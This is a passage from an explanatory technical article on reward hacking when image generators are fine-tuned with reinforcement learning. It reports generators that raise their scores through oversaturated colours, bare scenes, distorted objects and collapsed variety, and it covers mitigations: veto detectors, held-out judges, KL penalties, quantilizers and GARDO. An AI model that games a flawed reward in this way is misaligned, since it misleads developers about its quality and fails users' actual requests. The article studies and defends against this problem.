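where clip holds $\rho$ between the two limits. With $\delta = 0.2$, a step from a good picture earns nothing more once it has become 20 per cent likelier. The next round starts again from the new parameters, so after hundreds of rounds the generator can still end up far from where it began.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, avoid calculating the probabilities of steps. Their method scores finished pictures, blends them with noise as in pretraining, and trains on the blends with a version of the usual squared-error loss. It first turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1,

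$$q_i = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{Z},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

where $Z$ is a scaling factor. An average picture has a weight of 0.5. If $v$ is the true velocity for a blend, $v_{\text{old}}$ the old network's estimate and $v_\theta$ the new one's, the loss is

$$q\,\|v^+ - v\|^2 + (1-q)\,\|v^- - v\|^2$$

$$v^+ = (1-\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} + \beta v_\theta \qquad v^- = (1+\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} - \beta v_\theta$$

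With $\beta = 1$, $v^+$ is the new estimate, and $v^-$ is its mirror image across the old one. Suppose a pixel has a true velocity of −1.2 and an old estimate of −1.0. For a picture with a weight of 1, the loss is lowest when the new estimate is −1.2, so the network learns from its own picture as if it came from the training collection. For a weight of 0.5, the best estimate stays at −1.0. For a weight of 0, it is −0.8, which moves the network away from that picture. Zheng and colleagues found that training only on the good pictures made the generator collapse.

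GenEval, the test of objects, counts, colours and positions, can also be used as a reward. Flow-GRPO used it to raise Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 0.63 to 0.95, above GPT-4o's 0.84. DiffusionNFT reached 0.98 in about 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95.

An optimiser this effective will also exploit a flawed score faster. One of Liu and colleagues' runs reached 0.95 on GenEval, but its pictures got worse by other measures. Their rating from DeQA, a program that judges image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77, and their ImageReward score fell from 0.87 to 0.44. A run with a KL penalty, which kept the generator close to its base model, reached the same GenEval score with hardly any loss of quality. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that when GenEval is the only reward, such pictures contain the requested objects,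 but the background is often simplified or missing.

### Different scores, different faults

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) wanted to find which faults each kind of reward causes. They trained Janus-Pro, an open image model, with one reward at a time for about 3,000 steps and tracked a range of other scores throughout.

| Reward | What it measures | What went wrong |
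|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | Predicted human preference | Garish, oversaturated colours and less accurate objects |
| Grounding DINO | Whether an object detector finds what the prompt names | Bare scenes built around the objects, with less variety and realism |
| ORM | Whether a vision-language model thinks the picture fits the prompt | Similar bare scenes, often with duplicated or misshapen objects |
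| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | Both | Steadier scores, but colours still oversaturated |

Training on each reward mostly improved the scores that measured similar qualities. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM lowered the aesthetic scores, and training on HPSv2 lowered the scores for getting objects and meaning right. After about 1,200 steps, the HPSv2 run's scores began to collapse.

Distorted objects and bodies appeared under every reward, including bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why no reward prevented this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one picture that had visible defects and one that did not, and checked which picture each scorer rated higher. A tie counted as half a correct answer.

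| Scorer | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |

HPSv2 did no better than chance. The Aesthetic Score did worse than chance by a statistically significant margin, so some defects may raise the score of a generator trained on it.

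These results suggest why combining two rewards helped only partly. Grounding DINO gave both pictures the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs. On those pairs, HPSv2 alone would decide which picture got the higher combined score, and it was right only about half the time overall. Combining rewards works better when one can detect what the other misses, but it can't be expected to remove a fault that neither detects. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports that adding a preference reward to GenEval brought back the missing backgrounds, because people prefer pictures with richer scenes.

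ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' own remedy. It asks a vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic defects, and the score is the probability that the model gives to "no". A program refined the wording of the question automatically, using about 200 labelled pictures. None of the other scorers had been built for this task, so ArtifactReward's lead in the table is unsurprising. What it did in training is better evidence. The table shows results for the larger version of Janus-Pro on WISE, a test that GPT-4o marks:

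| Training reward | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPSv2 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Training the larger Janus-Pro on HPSv2 alone made its pictures prettier but less realistic than the base model's. Adding ArtifactReward more than reversed the loss of realism but also reduced the gain in beauty. The smaller Janus-Pro started from a much lower level, and HPSv2 training improved it on all three measures. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking by comparing a model with its own starting point, so the larger model's loss of realism under HPSv2 counts as hacking, while the smaller model's results do not. A weak generator may have more real faults that a crude reward can fix.

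### Preference mode collapse

A generator can also get a high score by settling on a narrow range of faces, styles or lighting, so that its pictures are each good but all alike. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this preference mode collapse in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*.

*DiverseGRPO* (2025) traces the problem to scoring each picture separately. Suppose half of a generator's pictures are watercolours, which score 1.0 on average, and half are glossy renderings, which score 1.1. Each round of training multiplies each style's share by $e$ to the power of its average score, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. After 10 rounds, glossy renderings make up 73 per cent of the pictures. After 50 rounds, they make up more than 99 per cent, although the overall average score has risen by only 0.05.

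To measure the damage, Chen and colleagues built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts that explicitly ask for different things, with 800 each for faces, artistic styles, layouts, and lighting and tone. They then trained FLUX.1 Dev on HPSv2.1 with Flow-GRPO, with a similar method called DanceGRPO, and with their own method, D²-Align.

| | Base model | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | D²-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
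| HPSv2.1 score | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.367 | 0.343 |
| Sameness of faces (lower is better) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Range of styles | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.253 |
| Range of layouts | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 | 0.636 |
| Range of lighting and tone | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO had the highest reward and the narrowest range on every measure, with a quarter of the base model's range of styles. The prompts named the styles, so users lost variety they had asked for. A user who requested a black-and-white photograph or a different face often got the model's usual style instead.

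D²-Align changes the reward. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered HPSv2.1's score for a glossy picture. They learned a similar adjustment automatically, as a shift in the list of numbers that represents the prompt, and used the shifted prompt to score pictures. The resulting model had a wider range than the base model and a higher score. They designed both the method and the benchmark it tops, so an independent test would be useful, but the losses from the other two methods are large.

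Collapse also hurts users who try the same prompt several times. The teacher's 67 per cent chance of getting a complete water-cycle diagram in five attempts assumes that the attempts are independent. If training makes all five nearly identical, her chance falls towards the 20 per cent of a single attempt.

### The Arena recipe

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public account of training a leading open generator against several rewards at once. It comes from the company that runs Arena, a public leaderboard based on visitors' votes. The researchers used DiffusionNFT to further train FLUX.2-dev, a model with 32 billion parameters. For each prompt, they generated 24 pictures and scored them in three ways.

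The first score is a preference reward model trained on about 5 million Arena votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on pictures from more than 100 generators. The trained generator won 53.7 per cent of comparisons with the base model when the reward model was trained on 10,000 votes, 60.7 per cent with 100,000, 61.1 per cent with 500,000 and 64.2 per cent with the full set. This slow growth is roughly consistent with Aouad and colleagues' law, although their law does not describe win rates.

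The second score is the share of "yes" answers on a checklist of what the prompt asks for, which averages 18 questions per prompt. The questions form a tree, so a picture with no skull automatically fails the question about whether the skull is tiny. A judge model answers the rest.

The third score is based on a checklist of what the picture should leave out, such as scenery behind a logo that should have no background. This score is useful only if the user wants to be taken literally. Someone who types "cat in red moccasins" leaves the rest of the picture open and may enjoy a garden or a rainy street. A language model therefore labelled each of the 10,000 training prompts as strict, neutral or open, and the third score applied only to the 3,140 strict ones. Two of the researchers labelled 400 other prompts by hand and agreed with the model 89.5 per cent of the time about whether a prompt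 was strict.

Ban and colleagues rescaled each score to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then added the scores with equal weight. They tested the trained generator by using two judge models to compare its pictures with the base model's for 1,000 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders.

| Training reward | Win rate, judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash | Win rate, judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
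| First checklist only | 0.366 | 0.367 |
| Preference only | 0.507 | 0.417 |
| Preference and first checklist | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| All three scores (first full recipe) | 0.642 | 0.561 |
| All three, with detectors as a veto | 0.635 | 0.567 |
| All three, with detectors as a bonus | 0.526 | 0.473 |
| First full recipe and veto version, merged | 0.660 | 0.572 |

A win rate of 0.5 means the trained generator did no better than the base model. Preference training alone, based on 5 million votes, produced almost no improvement according to Gemini and made the generator worse according to GPT-5.4. The images stayed attractive but lost requested content as training went on. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes the same trade-off in a generator trained on HPSv3, which scored highly while violating specific requirements in the prompt. Training on the checklist alone did even worse because the images lost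 detail and scenery. Training on both scores together produced a generator that clearly beat the base model under both judges.

The benefit of the third score is less certain. It added five points with Gemini but less than half a point with GPT-5.4, and each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Applying it to every prompt, strict or not, lowered Gemini's win rate from 0.642 to 0.605 and sometimes reduced a background to plain white.

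Ban and colleagues tried the same reward design on Ideogram 4, a model known for rendering text well. They added a spelling reward because training tended to damage this ability. The model trained on preferences alone won 26.6% of comparisons with the base model, and the model trained with the full recipe won 55.3%.

### Why a veto worked better than a bonus

The researchers examined 205 failures of the first full recipe and found two recurring faults that its rewards didn't catch. Some pictures contained garbled text that nobody had asked for, such as meaningless strings on a napkin. Others were photorealistic although the prompt had named another style, such as storybook illustration.

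Each fault has its own detector. The text detector uses the judge model to check whether a picture contains gibberish. The style detector uses it to compare the new picture with one that the base model made from the same prompt, and to pick the one that looks more like a photograph. Judging which of two pictures is more realistic is easier than judging whether a single picture is too realistic. Each detector runs only on prompts where it is relevant, so the style detector is off for prompts that request a photograph.

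A detector can enter the reward in two ways. As a bonus, it is one more score to add, so a clean picture gains points and a faulty one loses them. As a veto, it cancels any points the picture earned for preference. If $z$ is the rescaled preference score and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, the vetoed score is

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

If a picture is faulty, a preference score of 3 drops to 0, and a score of −1 stays at −1. A clean picture keeps its score.

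Suppose a prompt asks for a storybook illustration and the generator makes three pictures. A bonus term adds 0.6 to the score of a clean picture and subtracts 1.7 from the score of a faulty one. Rescaling gives roughly these values if three-quarters of all pictures are clean. This example leaves out the checklists.

| Picture | Preference | Total with a bonus | Total with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
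| Stunning photograph, wrong style | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Charming storybook scene | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Dull storybook scene | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

With a bonus, the photograph still ranks first because its looks outweigh the fault. With a veto, the fault rules it out however good it looks, and the charming storybook scene wins. Krea used the same principle when it gated the reward for its prompt expander.

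A larger penalty would also put the photograph last in this example, but any reward for satisfying a detector trains the generator to satisfy it whether or not the picture improves. A generator that never draws text, even on a shop sign, would get the bonus for clean text every time. Under the veto, avoiding text adds nothing to the score, so the generator still has to make a picture that people would like.

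The results fit this explanation. The veto scored 0.635 and the bonus 0.526. With PickScore in place of Arena's reward model, the gap was wider, at 0.571 to 0.419. But Ban and colleagues tried the bonus at only one weight, so a better-tuned bonus might close some of the gap. They also ran each experiment only once.

The veto also didn't raise the overall win rate, which was already 0.642 without any detectors, but it did change which comparisons the generator won. The veto version won more often through clean text and fidelity to the prompt. However, it clearly lost to the base model on 234 prompts, against 204 for the version without detectors. Only 92 prompts were clear losses for both versions. The researchers therefore averaged the two versions' parameter changes, and the merged model had the highest win rate.

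### Is a detector just another proxy?

Every detector is a proxy objective, and it covers only faults that somebody has already seen. The two detectors in the Arena recipe came from people reading through 205 failures, and neither checks for an evaporation arrow that points down. A generator trained against them can still raise its score with any exploit nobody has listed, or with gibberish that the judge model mistakes for writing. The same judge model also answers the checklists, so one blind spot could affect several parts of the reward.

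People who knew nothing about the detectors preferred the trained model's images, which is the best evidence against reward hacking. In blind votes on Arena, FLUX.2-dev rose from 1132.8 to 1202.1 points after training. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 69-point lead means winning about 60 per cent of direct comparisons. Voters can object to any fault they notice, including one that no detector covers, so the rating should not have risen so much if training had merely replaced the known faults with equally visible new ones.

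However, most of the gain came before the detectors were added. The first full recipe had already reached 1190.3, and the merged model added only about 12 points. These ratings have margins of error of 13 or 14 points, so the extra gain could be chance. The votes are good evidence for combining preference with checklists, but only weak evidence for detectors.

They are also the same kind of judgement that the preference reward model learned from, since Arena's visitors both supplied the 5 million votes for training and tested the result. The test shows that the generator didn't merely exploit errors in the reward model, which is a real achievement because generators often do. But it can't reveal a fault that visitors habitually overlook. The researchers also filtered out very short prompts for training and favoured visual descriptions over requests for slides, marketing material or text overlays.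 A teacher's brief request for a labelled diagram might well have been removed.

Detectors are still worth having, because a known fault will probably spread if it isn't penalized. Somebody has to keep adding detectors as new faults are found.

### How to detect reward hacking

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as scores rising while people judge the pictures to be worse. Developers can't detect this from the training score alone, so they need other checks, ideally set up before training starts.

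1. **Prepare a fixed test.** Choose about 300 prompts that play no part in training. Include some for which beauty is beside the point, such as diagrams, plain icons and deliberately gloomy scenes, and write down what each picture is for. Generate eight pictures per prompt with the base model and keep them.

2. **Choose held-out judges and test them first.** A held-out judge is a scorer that isn't part of the reward. It should differ from the reward in kind, because similar scorers share the same mistakes. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a KL penalty, ImageReward and the aesthetic score both went up, although different random seeds had begun to produce nearly the same picture. To test a judge, give it pairs of sound and visibly defective pictures, as Hong and colleagues did. A judge that gets about half of them right can't be trusted to notice those defects during training.

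3. **Compare with the base model side by side.** Save a copy of the generator every 30 training steps or so. For each test prompt, show a judge model one new picture and one from the base model, in both orders, and ask separately which follows the request better and which looks better. One overall verdict can hide a loss. In Ban and colleagues' preference-only run, the pictures went on looking at least as good as the base model's, while the win rate for following the prompt fell below one half and kept dropping. Use two judge models from different companies, since Gemini and GPT-5.4 disagreed by nine points about that same run.

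4. **Measure variety.** Have the new generator make eight pictures for each prompt too, and use DreamSim to measure the average difference between the 28 possible pairs. Compare this with the base model's figure. The loss can come very early. In a run that *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) describes, DreamSim variety fell from 0.302 to 0.179 within 30 steps, while ImageReward, a held-out judge, rose from 0.84 to 1.12. Some loss is healthy, because a base model that often miscounts giraffes has variety nobody wants. So also run prompts that name different styles, faces and layouts, as DivGenBench does, and check that the differences people asked for are still there.

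5. **Have people look at the pictures.** Give reviewers a random sample, without any scores, and ask them to describe anything wrong in their own words. If a fault affects 2 per cent of pictures, a sample of 150 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Then show them the highest-scoring pictures and the ones on which the reward and the held-out judges disagree most, because exploits tend to gather there. For pictures with a practical purpose, a reviewer should know what it is. Someone checking the water-cycle diagrams needs to follow every arrow.

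6. **Write the stopping rule in advance.** A developer who watches the reward climb will be tempted to continue. One reasonable rule is to stop if the win rate for following the prompt drops clearly below one half, if variety falls by more than a third without a good reason, or if reviewers find a new fault in more than 2 per cent of pictures. Stop as well if two checks in a row bring no improvement in the overall comparison. With 300 prompts, a win rate has a margin of about five points, so a drop from 0.52 to 0.49 means little.

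7. **Go back to the last copy that passed, and test it on new prompts.** The copy that did best on the test prompts probably had some luck. Ban and colleagues picked their best copies with the same 1,000 prompts that they used for the main results. On 791 prompts from another source, the first full recipe's win rate was 0.563 instead of 0.642, though these prompts were also simpler, which may explain part of the difference.

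8. **Fix the reward before training again.** Stopping early limits the damage but leaves the cause in place, as *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out, so another run with the same reward will probably find the same exploit. If reviewers have identified a new fault, add a detector for it as a veto. That detector is then part of the reward and can no longer serve as an independent check, so the next run needs a different judge and a fresh look by people.

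## Limiting how hard an imperfect score is pursued

A developer can guard against faults that no detector covers by keeping the score as it is and limiting how much it changes the generator. The usual way is to penalize the generator for moving away from its base model.

### The KL penalty

Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability that the base model draws picture $x$ for a given prompt, $p(x)$ the probability after training, and $r(x)$ the picture's score. Training maximises

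$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\,r(x)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is 0 when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the trained model generates more images that the base model rarely generates. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

A short calculation gives the best possible $p$. Define a new distribution by reweighting the base model:

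$$p^*(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(x) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)} + \beta\log Z$. Putting this into the objective leaves

$$J(p) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

Training can't change the first term. The second is never positive, and it reaches 0 only when $p$ equals $p^*$, so $p^*$ is the solution.

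He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, compare two pictures under this solution:

$$\frac{p^*(x_1)}{p^*(x_2)} = \frac{p_0(x_1)}{p_0(x_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x_1)-r(x_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the base model draws one picture a tenth as often as another, the rarer picture must score $2.3\beta$ points higher for the two to become equally common.

The three responses to the teacher's prompt in the earlier example show the effect of $\beta$. The correct diagram scored 0.62, the vague one 0.48 and the glowing valley 0.64. The first row of the table below shows how often the base model produces each. At $\beta = 0.01$, the valley becomes $\frac{0.02}{0.49}\,e^{0.02/0.01} \approx 0.30$ times as common as the correct diagram.

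| $\beta$ | Correct | Vague | Valley | Average score | True acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.620 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.55 |
| Near 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

A moderate penalty helps the teacher more than either extreme. But the average score rises all the way down the table, so a developer watching only the score would not know to stop at 0.03.

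The right value of $\beta$ also depends on the score's units. *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) describes a weight of 1 as a natural balance between reward and closeness to the base model. With these scores, a weight of 1 would barely change anything. If the developer multiplied every score by 100, the same weight would produce the row for 0.01.

In practice, nobody can calculate $p_0(x)$ for a whole picture, so the program calculates the divergence at each denoising step instead. In Flow-GRPO, each step draws the next blend from a bell curve. The base and trained models use curves of the same width $\sigma$ with different centres, so the divergence at that step is the squared distance between the centres divided by $2\sigma^2$. The penalty adds up these divergences over all the steps.

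### Prevention or delay

The evidence on KL penalties is mixed. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a penalised generator matched an unpenalised one on GenEval and kept nearly all its image quality. When they trained on PickScore instead, the penalty reduced the gain by about a tenth. PickScore rose from 22.34 to 23.31 with the penalty and to 23.41 without it, according to *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026). ImageReward, which they did not use for training in either run, was slightly higher with the penalty (1.28) than without it (1.24).

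However, *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports that a penalty mainly slows training. When penalised and unpenalised runs reached similar rewards, their pictures had similar faults. This comparison was made by eye, without counting the faults.

Both findings can be right, because whether a penalty helps depends on what a high score requires. A generator can pass nearly all of GenEval's checks and still draw proper backgrounds, so a penalty can steer it towards doing both. In the table above, though, a generator must draw some valleys to average more than 0.62, so a developer who insists on 0.63 will get valleys even with a penalty.

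*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that staying close to the base model also doesn't help when the scorer overrates something the base model already draws often. Suppose 80 per cent of a generator's water-cycle diagrams show vapour rising only from the sea, and training on a flawed score raises this to 95 per cent. The KL divergence from the base model is only 0.09, compared with 3.6 for picking the best of 100 pictures, but a teacher's chance of getting at least one complete diagram in five attempts falls from 67 per cent to 23 per cent.

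### Picking at random from the top tenth

A quantilizer limits the use of a score differently, by ranking the base model's possible outputs by score and picking one at random from the top fraction $q$. Jessica Taylor developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), she wanted an alternative to systems that always take the highest-scoring action, since that action may be a strange, unintended shortcut.

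Suppose one picture in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the score and therefore outranks every normal picture. Picking the highest-scoring picture from a batch of 1,000 returns an exploit whenever the batch contains one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ instead picks at random from the top 100. The batch contains one exploit on average, so the chance of picking one is 1 per cent.

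The rare-fault example from the discussion of Goodhart's law shows the downside of this safety. In that example, value and ordinary scoring error vary equally, and a random picture is worth 0.

| Rule | Chance of an exploit | Value, no fault | Value, with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random from the top tenth | 1% | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| Random from the top hundredth | 10% | 1.88 | 1.72 |
| Best of 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | 0.84 |

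Both cautious rules beat picking the best of 1,000 if the score has such a fault, but they give up much of the possible benefit if it doesn't. The best $q$ depends on how common the exploits are, which the developer usually doesn't know. With $q = 0.001$, the quantilizer would pick only exploits.

The protection comes from a simple limit. A quantilizer never makes any output more than $1/q$ times as likely as the base model does, so for any harm $c(x)$ that is never negative,

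$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[\,c(x)\,] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\,c(x)\,]$$

A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ makes no output more than 10 times as likely as it is under the base model, so its expected harm is at most 10 times the base model's, including harm that nobody thought to measure. A KL penalty sets no such cap. If an exploit with a base probability of one in 1,000 scores more than about $7\beta$ above every other output, the optimal model under the penalty will produce it most of the time. A quantilizer uses only the ranking of outputs, so the size of the exploit's lead makes no difference. This makes it much safer when scoring errors have heavy tails.

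The limit is useless when the base model often fails the user. If 80 per cent of its diagrams omit the arrows over soil, the formula caps the failure rate at 800 per cent, which rules out nothing. A scorer that rated those diagrams highest could fill the whole top tenth with them. A KL penalty relies on the base model too. In a small experiment in *Reward-Directed Score-Based Diffusion Models via q-Learning* (2024), researchers deliberately undertrained a base model, then tuned it with DPOK, which uses a KL penalty. The tuned model's samples were even further from the real data than the base model's.

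MIRI also warns that quantilizers do badly when they make many decisions in a row. Suppose an illustrator uses one to choose each of 20 pictures for a book. Each choice can multiply the probability of a bad picture by 10, so a particular bad set of 20 could become up to $10^{20}$ times as likely as under the base model. Similarly, three rounds of fine-tuning a generator on the top tenth of its own pictures could raise its harm to as much as 1,000 times the base model's.

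Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, adds that the best method depends on the direction of the score's errors. A quantilizer offers the best guarantee if the score can overrate outputs but can underrate them only by a limited amount. If overrating is limited but underrating is not, either copying the base distribution or maximising the score offers a better guarantee. Preference scores can err in both directions. HPSv3, for example, gives low scores to gloomy pictures that users explicitly requested.

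Carey also tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game. The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring recordings of people playing, and in all three tests they did better than programs trained to maximise the flawed score. But only one quantilizer, in the hopping-robot task, clearly beat a program that imitated all the recordings and ignored the score. In the other two tests, quantilizers did somewhat worse than that program. So there is decent evidence that quantilizers are safer than maximising the score, but not much that they are better than ignoring it.

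### Treating the score as a clue

A developer who writes a score usually has certain situations in mind, and the score may be a poor guide outside them. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose treating a written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the situations they considered:

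$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\,w^*\cdot\phi(\xi)\,]\big)$$

- $\tilde w$ is the list of weights in the written reward, and $w^*$ is the list the designer really intended.
- $\xi$ is the behaviour that the written reward produces in the situations the designer considered.
- $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of that behaviour, such as how much grass a robot crosses.
- $\lambda$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards.

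Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible $w^*$. If the written reward would have served two intended rewards equally well in those situations, it supports both equally.

In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava, which her reward doesn't cover. A robot that follows the reward literally may drive straight across. With inverse reward design, the robot doesn't treat lava as harmless, because any penalty for lava would have fitted the engineer's tests equally well. It compares routes under many possible rewards and chooses the one with the best worst case.

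The same reasoning can apply to a diagram. Suppose a developer tests a score on plain school posters, none of which has photographic scenery. A plain diagram scores 5 and one with scenery scores 6. The scenic diagram's true value to a class might differ from its score by −2, 0 or 2 points, and the tests can't show which, so it could be worth 4, 6 or 8. Its average is 6, so a developer maximising the average would still choose it, but one judging by the worst case would choose the plain diagram, because 4 is less than 5.

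In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that took their stated reward literally, even when the designer had given them no way to recognise lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when they first had to sort everything they saw into known kinds of terrain, because the literal robots could mistake lava for the target and the others found it harder to infer the intended reward from terrain that had already been sorted.

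However, caution can rule out good options. If the scenery would have helped the class, the worst-case rule leaves them 3 points worse off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which fits a grid of terrain much better than a picture.

### Penalising only suspicious pictures

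A KL penalty applied to every picture can prevent real improvements. He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw the right number of objects, using prompts for 1 to 9, then tested it on prompts for 10 and 11. The table gives the share of correct pictures.

| Training | 1 to 9 objects | 10 objects | 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.04$ | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
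| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| No penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The base model counted badly, so keeping the generator close to it also preserved bad counting.

GARDO, their own method, penalises only about a tenth of the pictures. To choose them, it compares the score used for training with two others, ImageReward and an aesthetic score. Suppose a picture beats 95 per cent of its batch on the training score but only 20 and 30 per cent on the other two. Subtracting the average of the other two gives a suspicion score of $0.95 - 0.25 = 0.70$, and GARDO penalises the pictures with the highest suspicion scores. As in inverse reward design, the method is more conservative where plausible versions of the goal conflict.

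GARDO also periodically replaces the base model in the penalty with a recent copy of the generator, so that the penalty doesn't hold back later progress. It gives extra credit to good pictures that look different from the others in their group. The next table shows results after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval.

| Training | GenEval | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.63 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
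| No penalty | 0.95 | 0.73 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 0.97 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO matched the full GenEval gain and avoided most of the damage. But its ImageReward result isn't independent evidence, because the method uses ImageReward to decide which pictures to penalise. On HPSv3, which was not used in training, GARDO scored slightly below the base model, while the ordinary penalty scored above it. A developer who cares more about general quality than GenEval might prefer the ordinary penalty.

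Moving the reference point also removes any fixed limit on how far the generator can drift. In a separate run that rewarded correctly spelled text, GARDO's HPSv3 score fell from 9.75 after 600 steps to 9.51 after 1,400, while its text score rose from 0.92 to 0.96. The decline is small, but it suggests that developers still need to decide when to stop training.

### Using the tuned model only at the end

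*ImageReFL* (Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues, 2025) uses the tuned model only for the later denoising steps, which fill in a picture's details. The base model does the early steps because those steps settle the composition and the poses of the figures.

They first tried this with ReFL, a method that, like DRaFT, passes the score's gradient back through a single late step. ReFL models needed to handle at least half of the steps to produce high-quality pictures, probably because they had learned to make their improvements early. ImageReFL trains the model specifically for late changes. It adds noise to a real photograph, has the model remove the noise, and rewards a high-scoring result. The usual squared-error loss and occasional rounds of ordinary ReFL keep the model from specialising too much.

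For Stable Diffusion XL, the base model does 35 of the 40 steps and the ImageReFL model only the last 5. These are the results after training on HPSv2.1:

| Method | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | Variety within a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL for all steps | 39.31 | 1.475 | 0.153 |
| ReFL for the last 20 steps | 37.02 | 1.445 | 0.232 |
| ImageReFL for the last 5 steps | 37.00 | 1.519 | 0.212 |

ImageReFL scored somewhat lower on the measure it was trained on, but it scored higher on ImageReward and produced more varied pictures. In a study with 20 participants and 4,800 votes, people found ImageReFL's pictures more varied than ReFL's 68.5 per cent of the time and more attractive 72.3 per cent of the time. On the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, people again found ImageReFL's pictures more varied, but they found them more attractive only 45.9 per cent of the time.

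A developer can move the switching point without retraining, or let users move it. But the program needs two sets of parameters, and late changes probably can't repair a bad layout. For example, five finishing steps are unlikely to add a puddle if the base model has left no room for one.

### Scores that survive a small change

Some exploits depend on fine patterns that hardly anyone would notice. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, counter these by replacing a picture's score with the worst score among nearly identical pictures:

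$$\tilde r(x) = \min_{\|\delta\| < \rho} r(x+\delta) \approx r\!\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\|\nabla r(x)\|}\right)$$

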